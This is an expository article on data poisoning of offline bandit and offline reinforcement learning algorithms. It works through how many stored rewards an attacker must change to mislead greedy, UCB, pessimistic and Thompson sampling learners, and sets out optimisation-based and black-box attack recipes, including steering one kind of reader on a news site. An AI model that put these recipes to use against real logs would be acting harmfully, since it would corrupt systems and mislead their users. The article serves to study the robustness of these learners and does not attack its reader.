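# How logged data lets an attacker steer offline bandit algorithms

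## What a log records and how a policy is learned from it

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses from a set of options and learns from the result of each choice. The name comes from the problem of a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates and can find the best one only by playing. Companies use these algorithms to pick news articles and advertisements, and researchers study them as a way to allocate medical treatments. Some bandit algorithms learn while they act, but offline ones learn from a log, a stored record of past choices and their results.

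Anyone who can tamper with the log can influence what an offline algorithm learns. Security researchers call this data poisoning. The amount of tampering needed depends on what the log contains and on the rule that turns the log into a decision.

### One visit, one record

Suppose a news site shows one article to each visitor. The articles are the *arms*, or actions. The *context* is what the site knows about the visitor before choosing an article, such as age, location and past reading. After showing the article, the site records a *reward* of 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 if not, so an article's average reward is its click-through rate. A *policy* is a rule for choosing which article to show in each context. The choice may be random. For example, a policy might show young readers the sports story with 90% probability and a different article otherwise.

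Each visit leaves a record with up to four fields, $(x, a, r, p)$: the context, the arm, the reward and the *propensity*. The propensity is the probability that the logging policy, the policy that ran the site at the time, would choose the article it showed. A site that picks uniformly at random from 20 articles has a propensity of 1/20 on every record. Some logs lack this field. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2011) describes a Yahoo log that held only the visitor's information, the displayed article and the click.

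The log does not record what the other 19 articles would have earned. A click on the sports story can therefore be used to evaluate only policies that would have shown that visitor the same story, whereas a labelled photograph can be used to test any image classifier, because the correct label does not depend on the classifier's guess. A live algorithm can fill the gaps by showing neglected articles, but it loses some clicks by doing so, and balancing exploration against earning clicks is the classic difficulty of bandit problems. An offline learner cannot collect more data. If the log contains 20 showings of an article, those 20 rewards are the only direct evidence about it, so there are few other rewards to offset a false one.

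### Four uses of a log

People call at least four different arrangements "offline", and a false record does not last equally long in all of them.

In the simplest setting, the learner learns a policy once from a fixed log. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studies a basic version in which the learner receives the number of records for each arm and the rewards in them, and returns a single arm. The learner's *regret* is the gap between the true mean reward of the best arm and that of the arm it returned. Because no further data arrives, an error in the log can permanently affect the policy.

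A live site may instead update its policy in batches. Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, describe a news site that serves visitors all day under one policy and computes a new one at night from the accumulated clicks. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, model this process as a buffer that stores a fixed number of rounds and then passes them to the algorithm together. An attacker can tamper with the data between collection and update. The effect on the new policy lasts at least until the following update, when a fresh batch of clicks may undo it.

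In a *warm start*, an online algorithm learns first from a stored log and then from live visitors. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) defines the algorithm's count for each arm as the offline count plus the online count, and its mean reward as one average over both. A false record from before the launch therefore carries as much weight as a real click afterwards. It also raises the arm's count, which makes the algorithm underestimate its uncertainty about that arm.

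The fourth use is *replay*, which tests an online algorithm on old data. Running a new algorithm on live traffic is expensive and may annoy readers, and a simulator brings in the errors of whoever built it. The method of Li and colleagues needs neither. It assumes that the logging policy picked among $K$ articles uniformly at random, and goes through the log one record at a time:

1. Show the algorithm the context of the next record and let it choose an article.
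2. If it chooses the article that the record contains, reveal the reward, add the record to the algorithm's history and count the reward towards its score.
3. If it chooses any other article, discard the record and leave the algorithm as it was.

The score is the total reward divided by the number of records kept. Because the logging policy chose at random, the algorithm's choice matches the record with probability $1/K$, regardless of the context or what the reward would have been. The kept records are therefore like a sample of real visits. Li and colleagues use this to prove that, on a long enough log, every possible history is as likely under replay as it would have been live, so the score is unbiased. They also found that offline and live click rates were close on Yahoo's front page.

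Replay needs $KT$ records on average to keep $T$ of them, so with 20 articles it discards 95% of the log. For a fixed policy, the error shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{K/L}$ for a log of $L$ records. Learning algorithms have no such general guarantee, and Li and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose one of two arms always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and an algorithm commits to one of them permanently based on a feature of its first visitor that is equally likely to take either of two values. Its expected score is 0.5, but every run returns 0 or 1, however long the log. Replay also works with logs from other randomized policies, but it then needs a further step that rejects some records and so loses even more data.

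Replay can also compare more than recommendation algorithms. If the arms are competing models and the stored samples are their past outputs with scores attached, a bandit algorithm can search for the best model without anyone generating new outputs. The scores often come from a *reward model*, a function, typically a neural network, that computes a reward for each stored item. The rewards then depend on the reward model as well as the stored records.

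### Turning records into a choice

Leave the context aside for a moment and treat all visitors alike. The most obvious estimate of an article's worth is its *empirical mean*, the average reward over the $N_a$ records that show article $a$:

$$\hat\mu_a = \frac{1}{N_a}\sum_{i:\,a_i=a} r_i$$

A *greedy* learner picks the article with the highest empirical mean, ignoring that an average over 20 visits is less reliable than one over 10,000.

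The *upper confidence bound* rule, or UCB, adds a bonus for uncertainty. In the version that both Liu and Shroff and Zeng and colleagues attack, the algorithm at round $t$ picks the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_a + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_a}}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how noisy the rewards are. An arm gets a high value either because it has done well or because the algorithm knows little about it. Online this makes sense. If the algorithm picks an arm out of ignorance, the pick brings in a new reward, the bonus shrinks, and a bad arm soon loses its place.

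*Pessimism* reverses the sign. The learner picks the arm with the highest lower confidence bound, or LCB, which is the empirical mean minus a penalty $b_a$. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use, for rewards between 0 and 1 and $K$ arms,

$$\hat\mu_a - b_a, \qquad b_a = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{2N_a}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the allowed probability of error. An arm with no records gets a mean of 0 and a penalty of 1.

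An invented log with two articles shows how much the rules can differ. The width in the table is $b_a$ with $\delta = 0.05$. The upper bound adds this width, and the lower bound subtracts it.

| Article | Showings | Clicks | Empirical mean | Width | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 500 | 0.050 | 0.015 | 0.065 | 0.035 |
| B | 20 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.331 | 0.431 | −0.231 |

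The greedy rule and the upper bound both select B based on two clicks, while the lower bound selects A. Xiao and colleagues point out that all three rules pick the arm with the highest $\hat\mu_a + \alpha/\sqrt{N_a}$, where $\alpha$ is positive for the optimistic upper bound, zero for the greedy rule and negative for the pessimistic lower bound.

These rules score arms. To score a whole policy, including one that treats different readers differently, analysts often use the *inverse propensity estimate*. For a policy $\pi$ that shows article $a$ in context $x$ with probability $\pi(a\mid x)$, and a log of $n$ records, it is

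$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{p_i}$$

The division by $p_i$ corrects for the habits of the logging policy. If the old policy showed the sports story to a certain kind of reader only one time in ten, and the new policy would always show it, each such click counts ten times, standing in for the nine visits on which those readers saw something else. More formally, the logging policy picks article $a$ with probability $p(a\mid x)$, so for a given reader the expected contribution of a record is

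$$\sum_a p(a\mid x)\,\bar r(x,a)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{p(a\mid x)} = \sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\bar r(x,a)$$

where $\bar r(x,a)$ is the true average reward. The propensities cancel, and the right-hand side is what the new policy would earn from that reader. This works only if the recorded propensities are true and the logging policy gave some chance to everything the new policy would do. Very small propensities also produce very large weights, which analysts often cap.

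Replay is closely related to inverse propensity scoring. Under uniform logging every propensity is $1/K$, so for a policy that always shows the same article in a given context, a matching record has weight $K$ and any other record has weight zero. Both methods score such a policy from the same matching records, and they differ only in that inverse propensity scoring divides by the expected number of matches, while replay divides by the actual number.

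### Coverage, and the case for pessimism

*Coverage* is how often the log contains the actions that a policy under consideration would choose. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure it with a single number, $C^*$. Without contexts, $C^* = 1/\mu(a^*)$, where $\mu(a^*)$ is the probability that the logging policy picks the best arm. If the logging policy shows the best article on one visit in 50, then $C^* = 50$. With contexts, $C^*$ depends on the worst-covered kind of reader. For example, a log may record thousands of visits on which an article was shown, but hardly any by readers over sixty.

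The greedy rule can fail even when nearly all the logged choices are the best arm, because a bad arm that was rarely tried can look good by luck. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares the problem to choosing an archer for a competition after letting each candidate shoot once. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the centre by luck. For any log of 500 records or more, Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a problem in which over 90% of the logged choices are the best one and the greedy learner still loses almost 0.3 on average, on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

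*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-armed example of how the greedy rule can fail. The good arm has a true mean reward of 1 and the bad arm 0, and the rewards have normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. The log has one record of the bad arm, and the rest are of the good arm. The bad arm's one recorded reward is 1 or higher about one time in six, and the good arm's average is below 1 half the time. When both happen, the greedy rule picks the wrong arm, so it errs with a probability of at least 7.5%, however many records of the good arm there are.

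Pessimism repairs this, and the proof takes one line. Suppose every true mean $\mu_a$ lies within $b_a$ of its empirical mean, which holds with high probability when the data are genuine. Write $a^*$ for the best arm and $\hat a$ for the arm with the highest lower bound. Then

$$\mu_{a^*} \le (\hat\mu_{a^*} - b_{a^*}) + 2b_{a^*} \le (\hat\mu_{\hat a} - b_{\hat a}) + 2b_{a^*} \le \mu_{\hat a} + 2b_{a^*}$$

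The middle step holds because $\hat a$ won the comparison. The loss is at most twice the penalty on the best arm and does not depend on the counts for the other arms. About $N/C^*$ of the $N$ records show the best arm, so the loss shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{C^*/N}$. The learner does not need to know $C^*$, and the same argument works for any well-covered arm in place of the best one. A log from an ordinary business, which tried a few sensible things often and most things rarely, is therefore good enough. This is the main reason pessimism became the usual answer to poor coverage, both in bandits and in offline reinforcement learning, the wider problem in which actions also change the situations that follow. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it "common sense" that pessimism is the key to efficient offline learning.

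Xiao and colleagues show, however, that in the worst case over all problems, the optimistic, greedy and pessimistic rules all come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible regret. None of them is best on every problem. If the log has many records of bad arms and few of good ones, optimism does better, since it picks an arm the log has not already shown to be bad. Such logs are rare, which favours pessimism. When Xiao and colleagues gave a random subset of $k$ arms unlimited data and the rest one record each, the regret bound for LCB was lower than the bound for UCB with a probability of at least $1 - 1/k$. This result compares only upper bounds, but they supported it with simulations on synthetic problems.

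When the logging policy chooses the best arm more than half the time, Rashidinejad and colleagues find that picking the arm that appears most often in the log does better than the pessimistic method LCB, with an error that shrinks exponentially in the number of records. This rule ignores the rewards, so an attacker can't mislead it by changing them but could by adding records. With two or more contexts, however, LCB is optimal up to logarithmic factors at every level of coverage.

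All these guarantees depend on the assumption at the start of the proof. The penalty $b_a$ accounts for random sampling error but not for rewards that someone has altered.

### What an attacker can change, know and spend

In the two-article log, an attacker might want the pessimistic learner to show B, which is then called the *target arm*. B has 2 clicks in 20 showings. If the attacker changes 6 of its zeros to ones, in a log of 10,020 records, B's mean rises to 0.4 and its lower bound to 0.069, above A's 0.035. B's small number of records gave it a low lower bound, but it also means that a few changed rewards can move its average a lot. Pessimism does narrow the choice of targets somewhat. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* notes that a pessimistic learner keeps to policies that the data cover, whatever the rewards are. If B had been shown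 only once, its lower bound would have been below zero even if that showing had received a click.

Changing stored rewards in this way is called *reward poisoning*. Ma and colleagues and Liu and Shroff both assume an attacker who can do this. Ma and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an attacker who breaks into the news site's systems at night, before the update. *Record injection* adds false entries and leaves the genuine ones unchanged. The attacker does not need access to the database, only a way to pass as a visitor or a reviewer. In the example, seven invented clicks on B would be enough, one more than with reward poisoning, because each new record also raises the number of times B was shown.

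If the site uses the inverse propensity estimate, an attacker can also steer the result by changing recorded propensities. Changing one from 0.1 to 0.01 makes a real click beside it count 100 times instead of 10. If a reward model computes the rewards, an attacker can alter the model and leave every record intact. Zeng and colleagues cite 2026 work by Hosseini and co-authors that does this before an offline bandit trains. An attacker could also change contexts or delete records. Ma and colleagues mention both in a footnote but consider only changes to rewards, to keep the exposition simple. They add that their method extends to these stronger attacks, though the attacker's optimization problem could then become combinatorial.

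The papers also differ in what the attacker knows. Ma and colleagues assume the attacker has full knowledge of the algorithm and all past data. In Liu and Shroff's offline setting, the attacker knows the algorithm but not the true mean rewards. Zeng and colleagues' attacker can read the genuine log and knows the learner's policy, the range of valid rewards and the length of the run, but cannot interfere after launch. These assumptions are generous to the attacker, so results that depend on them are better evidence of an algorithm's fragility than of the likelihood of an attack.

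*Attack cost* is the size of the attacker's change, which can be measured in several ways. Zeng and colleagues count injected records, because each fake interaction takes resources to produce. Ma and colleagues sum the squared changes to the rewards, and Liu and Shroff minimize the same sum in their offline attacks. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) uses the total absolute change. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) lets the attacker corrupt a share $\varepsilon$ of the time steps.

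Attack sizes measured in different units can't be compared directly. Turning six zeros into ones is a change of 6 whether measured by number of records, total absolute change or sum of squared changes, but 0.06% as a share of the log. If the attacker may write any number into the reward field, adding about 0.27 to each of B's 20 rewards has the same effect on the learner, and the sum of squares drops from 6 to about 1.4. But this attack changes 20 records instead of six, and it leaves fractions in a column that should contain only zeros and ones, which a simple check would catch. A small sum of squares is therefore weak evidence that an attack would go unnoticed.

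The arithmetic for article B was possible because the log was fixed. An attacker who has a copy of the log and knows the rule can run the learner privately on altered data, see what it decides, and change the real log only once the alteration works. If the algorithm chooses partly at random, the attacker can't be certain of the result, so Liu and Shroff require only that the learner pick the target arm with high probability. Attacking a live system is harder because the attacker must intercept rewards as they arrive and keep its access throughout. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* distinguishes two models, and in the weaker one the attacker must also choose its change to the reward before it sees which arm the learner has chosen, whereas a finished log already records every choice.

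An online algorithm that wrongly favours B shows B to real visitors, and its estimate of B falls when they don't click. A policy learned once from a fixed log gets no such correction, and a policy updated in batches has to wait for the next batch to get it. If an online algorithm is warm-started from the log, real visitors' responses dilute estimates that the log has made too high. Estimates that are too low take longer to correct, because the algorithm seldom shows those articles and the clicks that would raise their estimates arrive late or never.

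## Changing stored rewards to mislead three standard algorithms

We can count exactly how many false rewards it takes to change a learner's choice in a small log. Suppose arm A has 60 clicks in 100 showings and arm B has 4 clicks in 10. An attacker wants the learner to choose B and can change a recorded click to a non-click or a non-click to a click.

A greedy learner compares the means, 0.6 and 0.4, and picks A. If the attacker turns three of B's zeros into ones, B's mean rises to 0.7 and the learner picks B. Two changes would only produce a tie. The attacker could instead erase clicks on A, but that takes 21 changes because A's mean has to fall to 0.39.

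For the two rules that account for uncertainty, let each arm's interval extend $\sqrt{\ln(2/0.05)/(2n)}$ on either side of its mean, where $n is the number of showings. This distance is 0.136 for A and 0.429 for B, so A's interval runs from 0.464 to 0.736 and B's from −0.029 to 0.829. UCB picks B even without an attack because B's interval has the higher upper end, while a pessimistic learner goes by the lower ends and picks A. To make the pessimistic learner pick B, an attacker must raise B's mean to at least 0.894. That takes nine clicks in ten showings, so the attacker must change five records.

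| Rule | Choice before the attack | Changed records, B only | Changed records, A only | Invented clicks on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | A | 3 | 21 | 6 |
| UCB | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pessimism | A | 5 | 50 | 14 |

The last column covers an attacker who can only add records. Six invented clicks give B 10 clicks in 16 showings, a mean of 0.625. Misleading the pessimistic algorithm takes 14 invented clicks, which give B 18 clicks in 24 showings and a lower bound of 0.473.

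Under pessimism the attacker must change more records, but five is still less than 5% of this log. The two-article example used a slightly wider interval because it had to hold for both arms at once, and that width would raise the number here to six. If B had been shown six times or fewer, no change to its rewards would be enough.

### The smallest change that closes a gap

Some systems record rewards that can take any value, such as revenue or viewing time. An attacker can then spread a small change over many records, and the smallest change needed to mislead the algorithm has a simple formula.

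Let A have $m$ records and B have $n$, and let A's mean be higher by $g$. Write $e_i$ for the change to record $i$. To bring the two means level, the changes must satisfy

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in B} e_i-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in A} e_i = g$$

The left-hand side is the inner product of the vector of changes $e$ with a vector $c$ that has the entry $1/n$ for each record of B and $-1/m$ for each record of A. The squared length of $c$ is $n\cdot\frac{1}{n^2}+m\cdot\frac{1}{m^2}=\frac1n+\frac1m$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is at most the product of the two lengths, so

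$$\|e\|_2 \;\ge\; \frac{g}{\sqrt{1/m+1/n}}$$

The attacker reaches this minimum by making $e$ proportional to $c$, which means adding $gm/(m+n)$ to every reward of B and subtracting $gn/(m+n)$ from every reward of A. In the log above, the attacker adds 0.182 to each of B's ten rewards and subtracts 0.018 from each of A's hundred. This change has a norm of 0.603, compared with 1.73 for changing three zeros to ones. Any small extra amount breaks the tie in B's favour.

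The minimum change an attacker needs depends mostly on the arm with fewer records, because it is always below $g\sqrt{n}$, however large $m$ is. If A had a million records instead of a hundred, the minimum would rise only from 0.603 to 0.632. If the log's 110 records were split evenly between the arms, with the same gap in means, it would be 1.05. With 100 records of A and one of B, it would be about 0.2. Making the attack harder therefore requires more data on the rare arm, because more data on the popular one adds almost no protection.

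If the attacker instead wants to minimize the total absolute change, they should alter only the arm with fewer records, which takes a total change of $g\cdot\min(m,n)$. Here that is $0.2\times10=2$. An attacker who can change only whole clicks needs the next whole number above 2, which matches the three changes found earlier.

Both formulas also work for UCB and pessimism if $g$ is the gap between the two bounds, because the bonus or penalty depends only on the counts, which changing rewards does not affect. For the pessimistic learner this gap is 0.494, and ten times that is 4.94, which rounds up to five changed clicks.

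### Attacks on ε-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling

Liu and Shroff generalize this kind of calculation. In their model, a buffer stores $T$ rounds of data, and the attacker replaces each reward $r_t$ with $r_t+\epsilon_t$ before the algorithm receives the data. The attacker looks for the smallest sum of squared changes that makes the algorithm choose the target arm $a^*$ at round $T+1$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The form of this condition depends on the algorithm.

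The *ε-greedy* algorithm usually picks the arm with the highest mean, but with a small probability $\alpha_t$ it picks at random to keep exploring. The attacker can't control the random picks, so it only has to give the target the highest mean. Write $\tilde\mu_a$ for the mean of arm $a$ after the attack and $\xi$ for a small positive margin that rules out ties. The attacker's problem is

$$\min_{\epsilon}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde\mu_{a^*}\ge\tilde\mu_a+\xi\ \text{ for every other arm } a$$

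With $K$ arms, the algorithm then misses the target with probability at most $\frac{K-1}{K}\alpha_{T+1}$. For five arms and $\alpha_t=1/t$, this probability is less than one in a thousand after 1,000 rounds. The attacker can compute the changes without knowing $\alpha_t$.

For UCB, the attacker replaces the means in the constraint with the UCB indices, which are the means plus the bonuses:

$$\tilde\mu_{a^*}+3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log (T+1)}{N_{a^*}}}\ \ge\ \tilde\mu_a+3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log (T+1)}{N_a}}+\xi$$

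Since the bonuses are constants, both problems are quadratic programs with linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly. A solution always exists if rewards can take any value, because the attacker can lower each rival arm's rewards until that arm falls below the target. The optimal solution raises the target's rewards and lowers only those of the strongest rivals, adding as much in total to the target's rewards as it removes from theirs. Liu and Shroff note that the approach also works on many algorithms that use empirical means, including those that try all arms equally for a while and then commit to the best.

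Thompson sampling looks harder to attack. For each arm, it draws a random value from the posterior distribution, which describes the likely values of the arm's mean given the data, and it picks the arm with the highest draw. The exact probability that the target wins is an integral over the draws of all the arms, and it is difficult to optimize. Liu and Shroff avoid it with a union bound: the probability that some rival beats the target is at most the sum of the probabilities that each rival does. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, the usual form of the algorithm draws from a normal distribution with mean $\tilde\mu_a$ and variance $\sigma^2/N_a$, so the attacker can require

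$$\sum_{a\ne a^*}\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tilde\mu_a-\tilde\mu_{a^*}}{\sigma\sqrt{1/N_a+1/N_{a^*}}}\right)\le\delta$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the target's mean is at least as high as every rival's, all the arguments of $\Phi$ are zero or negative, and $\Phi$ is convex there. The problem then becomes a convex program, which is again easy to solve. Its solution may cost more than the true minimum, because the union bound overstates the chance of failure, but it always meets the attacker's goal.

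With two arms the union bound is exact, and the minimum-change formula shows what the random draws cost the attacker. The target must now lead by $z\sigma\sqrt{1/m+1/n}$, where $z$ is about 1.64 for $\delta=0.05$. Adding this lead to the gap $g$ and dividing by $\sqrt{1/m+1/n}$ gives a total cost of

$$\frac{g}{\sqrt{1/m+1/n}}+z\sigma$$

The required change to the rewards grows by $z\sigma$, whatever the size of the log. For the hand-worked log, with $\sigma=0.5$ as a rough value for clicks, it grows from 0.60 to 1.43.

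### What the simulations measured

Liu and Shroff tested the three attacks on simulated bandits with five arms. The target arm had a true mean reward of 0, the other four had means drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. In each of 1,000 trials, they ran the algorithm for 1,000 rounds, computed the attack and altered the log. They measured the size of each attack as the norm of the changes divided by the norm of the original rewards, a ratio introduced by Ma and colleagues.

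All the attacks succeeded. The ratio stayed below 10% for ε-greedy, 2% for UCB and 5% for Thompson sampling.

We learn little from the success rate, because a trial counted as a success if the altered log met the attacker's constraint, and the attacker had computed the changes to meet it. The size of the changes is more informative, but dividing their norm by the norm of the rewards makes them look small when the log is long. The norm of the rewards grows with every record, while the norm of the changes depends mainly on the few records of the target arm. In a typical trial, the best arm has a mean of about 0.8 and fills most of the 1,000 rounds, so the norm of the rewards is about 25. A ratio of 10% then corresponds to changes with a norm of 2.5, which is enough to raise a single reward by 2.5, well outside the range of ordinary rewards in this simulation.

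The three figures also come from different logs, since each algorithm collected its own. The Thompson sampling result is further in doubt because Liu and Shroff print the posterior mean as $\tilde\mu_a/\sigma^2$, where the usual form has $\tilde\mu_a$. With $\sigma=0.1$, this makes differences between arms a hundred times larger relative to the random spread. If their code used the printed version, the 5% figure describes an algorithm much less random than ordinary Thompson sampling, and attacking the usual version would require somewhat larger changes to the rewards.

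The simulated attacker could also write any number into the reward field. Jun, Li and colleagues (2018) make a similar assumption for attacks on live algorithms in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, and note that bounded or discrete rewards would need a new analysis. In a finished log of clicks, limiting rewards to 0 or 1 increases the total change the attacker must make but doesn't make planning much harder. Against the greedy or UCB rule, an attacker can go through every possible number of clicks to add to the target, work out how many each rival must lose, and choose the combination with the smallest total change.

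### Why UCB is cheap to mislead once

Liu and Shroff don't explain why misleading UCB takes only small changes to the stored rewards, but it follows from how the algorithm collects data. Each pick shrinks the chosen arm's bonus, while the bonuses of neglected arms slowly rise, because $\log t$ grows and their counts do not. Eventually a neglected arm has the highest index, and UCB picks it again. After a long run the indices are therefore close together, even if the means are far apart.

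Suppose the best arm has a mean of 0.8 after 980 showings, and the target has one showing with a reward of 0. With $\sigma=0.1$, the best arm's index at round 1,001 is 0.825 and the target's is 0.789, so the attacker has to close a gap of less than 0.04. Against ε-greedy with the same log, the attacker would have to close the full gap of 0.8 between the means.

The indices are not exactly equal because picking a rarely tried arm even once sharply lowers its bonus. A second showing of the target with a reward of 0 would cut its bonus from 0.79 to 0.56 and increase the size of the attack's change to the rewards to about 0.38. This is 1.5% of the norm of the rewards, still within the 2% seen in the simulations.

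The effect of such a small change may not last, however, if UCB keeps updating after each visitor. In the hand-worked log, UCB starts by picking B but switches to A after just two more showings of B without a click.

When Liu and Shroff attacked live algorithms over 100,000 rounds, the ranking by how much the attacker had to change the rewards was different, and UCB required the largest change of the three. Their online attacker lowers the reward when the algorithm picks an arm other than the target, and UCB keeps going back to the other arms, while ε-greedy and Thompson sampling settle quickly. The 2% figure is therefore the change needed to control one decision by UCB, and an attacker who wants to control it for longer has to change the rewards more.

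### When the attacker doesn't know the algorithm

These attacks assume that the attacker knows which algorithm the company will run on the log, which the company has no reason to publish. In a simple bandit, an attacker who doesn't know can plan for whichever likely algorithm requires the most changes. In the hand-worked log, changing five records of B gives it a mean of 0.9, and the greedy rule, UCB and pessimism then all choose B. That is two more records than the attacker would need to change if it knew the learner was greedy.

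Xu, Gumaste and Singh's *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* presents the *policy contrast attack*, which works without knowledge of the learning algorithm. It targets multi-step offline reinforcement learning problems rather than bandits, and the paper tests it on simulated robots learning to move. The attacker wants the robot to perform badly, whatever bad behaviour it learns, whereas Liu and Shroff's attacker promotes one chosen arm.

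The attack relies on one assumption about the victim, that it will find nearly the best policy among those the data cover. Competent pessimistic algorithms should all do this, however different their internal workings. The attacker can therefore predict the outcome without knowing the algorithm: if a bad policy looks better than every good one in the altered data, the victim will learn a bad one. The attacker prepares the data as follows:

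1. Copy the dataset, reverse the sign of every reward and train on the result. This produces a policy close to the worst that the data cover.
2. Train on the genuine rewards to find a good policy. Lower the rewards in the copy for actions close to those of this policy, and train again to find a different good policy. Repeat until there are five.
3. Go through the original records. If the action is close to what the bad policy would do, raise its reward, and raise it more the closer the match.
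4. If the action is close to what one of the good policies would do and not to the bad one, replace its reward with a low value.

Steps 3 and 4 work best together. If the attacker only lowers the rewards of good policies, the victim may find a good one that the attacker missed. If the attacker only promotes the bad policy, the victim may still settle on a good one during training, because the altered rewards are harder to learn from.

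Xu and colleagues tested the attack on six combinations of dataset and learning algorithm, and always trained the attacker's policies with a different algorithm from the victim's. They gave the attack the same budget as one that reverses the sign of a random 30% of the rewards. This budget limits both the largest change to a single reward and the total absolute change.

| Training data | Sum of the six scores |
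|---|---|
| Genuine rewards | 488.4 |
| Random 30% of rewards reversed | 414.3 |
| Policy contrast attack | 331.4 |
| All rewards reversed | 99.3 |

The policy contrast attack cut the total score by 32%, and random reversals cut it by 15%. Most of the loss from random reversals came from one dataset, and they did little harm on the other five. The damage therefore depends heavily on how the attacker uses its budget, and a test with random errors can make an algorithm look safer than it is.

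Results varied widely around these averages. One learner fell from 80.2 to 31.9 under the policy contrast attack, while another fell only from 91.0 to 76.2. On two of the six combinations, attacks that Xu and colleagues had adapted from work on live learning did more damage. In a separate test on one dataset, the attack worked against all four algorithms they tried, but it harmed AWAC much less than the others. "Universal" therefore describes the attacker's aim rather than an equal effect on every learner. The attacker also needed the whole dataset and had a large budget, although the attack still worked at 20% reversals.

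### Later attacks and a limit

Later work relaxes some of these requirements, mostly by changing something other than rewards. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that groups similar situation-action pairs, finds sequences of these groups that are rare in the data, and alters the records so that the rare sequences become common ones. The learner then has thousands of examples of, say, driving straight, but almost none of turning a corner.

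Zhou and colleagues report that altering 1% of the data, with a perturbation size of 5%, can reduce performance by 90%. An attacker with access to only 1% of the data achieved 86% of the effect of an attacker with full access. They motivate the method with an upper bound on the learner's error that grows exponentially with the length of a poorly covered sequence. The experiments are stronger evidence than the bound, which only limits how large the error can be. As in the bandit example, a small change does the most damage in the thinly covered part of the log.

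He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Free Action Poisoning in Offline RL via Conditional Shapley Value Estimation*, object that the policy contrast attack needs a dataset with rewards, which recordings of human drivers, for example, usually lack. Their attacker uses a small set of expert examples to estimate which actions matter most, then replaces those actions. This lowered one learner's score on a simulated hopping robot from 106.8 to 23.4. Replacing randomly chosen actions lowered it to 31.5, so the careful selection added only a little to the damage. He, Yu and colleagues do not state how many actions they replaced or compare their attack with the policy contrast attack.

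In some problems, reward poisoning cannot succeed with only a little tampering. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies live learners in multi-step problems where rewards are a linear function of known features. It gives a convex program that tests whether an attacker can impose a given policy with tampering that becomes negligible per round. If the attacker cannot, the total tampering required grows in proportion to the length of the run, even against a standard algorithm with no special defences.

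A one-step example shows where this resistance comes from. Suppose a learner estimates rewards from an article's features, and the target's features lie exactly halfway between those of two other articles. The target's estimated reward is then always the average of the other two, so the fitted model can't rank the target above both, whatever the attacker writes in the log. Using learned linear approximations of simulated control tasks, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues found that their test also predicted which tasks were hard to attack, but they offer no guarantee for the original tasks. The three algorithms that Liu and Shroff attacked lack this protection because they estimate each arm separately, so an attacker can change one arm's mean without affecting any other.

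## Changing clicks in a news log to steer one kind of reader

A news site that personalizes its front page has to predict how each kind of reader will respond to an article, rather than use one average for everyone, because a story that students like may bore pensioners. This lets an attacker target one kind of reader. Ma and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants readers from certain political bases to see a particular article, and they show how to do this by changing stored clicks. Liu and Shroff studied attacks on bandits without contexts a year later.

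The attacker has to edit particular stored records. Ma (2021) points out in *Adversarial Attacks in Sequential Decision Making and Control* that an insider could do this.

### How the site predicts a click

Each reader's context is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers. For each article $a$, the site estimates a vector of weights $\theta_a$ and predicts the reward as $x^\top\theta_a$, a weighted sum of the reader's features. It fits the weights by *ridge regression*, which minimizes the squared prediction errors plus $\lambda$ times the squared length of the weight vector. The solution is

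$$\hat\theta_a = V_a^{-1}X_a^\top y_a,\qquad V_a = X_a^\top X_a+\lambda I$$

Here $X_a$ has one row for each visit on which the site showed article $a$, and $y_a$ lists the rewards from those visits. The site then shows the article with the highest value of

$$x^\top\hat\theta_a+\alpha_a\|x\|_{V_a^{-1}},\qquad \|x\|_{V_a^{-1}}=\sqrt{x^\top V_a^{-1}x}$$

The second term is the uncertainty bonus. It is large when few readers like $x$ have seen the article. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, introduced this rule as LinUCB, with the same $\alpha$ for every article. In a replay of Yahoo's front-page data, it earned 12.5% more clicks than a standard algorithm that ignores the context. Ma and colleagues attack a close relative called OFUL, in which

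$$\alpha_a=\sigma\sqrt{2\log\frac{\sqrt{\det V_a/\det(\lambda I)}}{\delta}}+\sqrt{\lambda}\,S$$

where $S$ is an upper limit on the length of the true weight vector. This $\alpha_a$ rises slowly as the site collects more data on the article.

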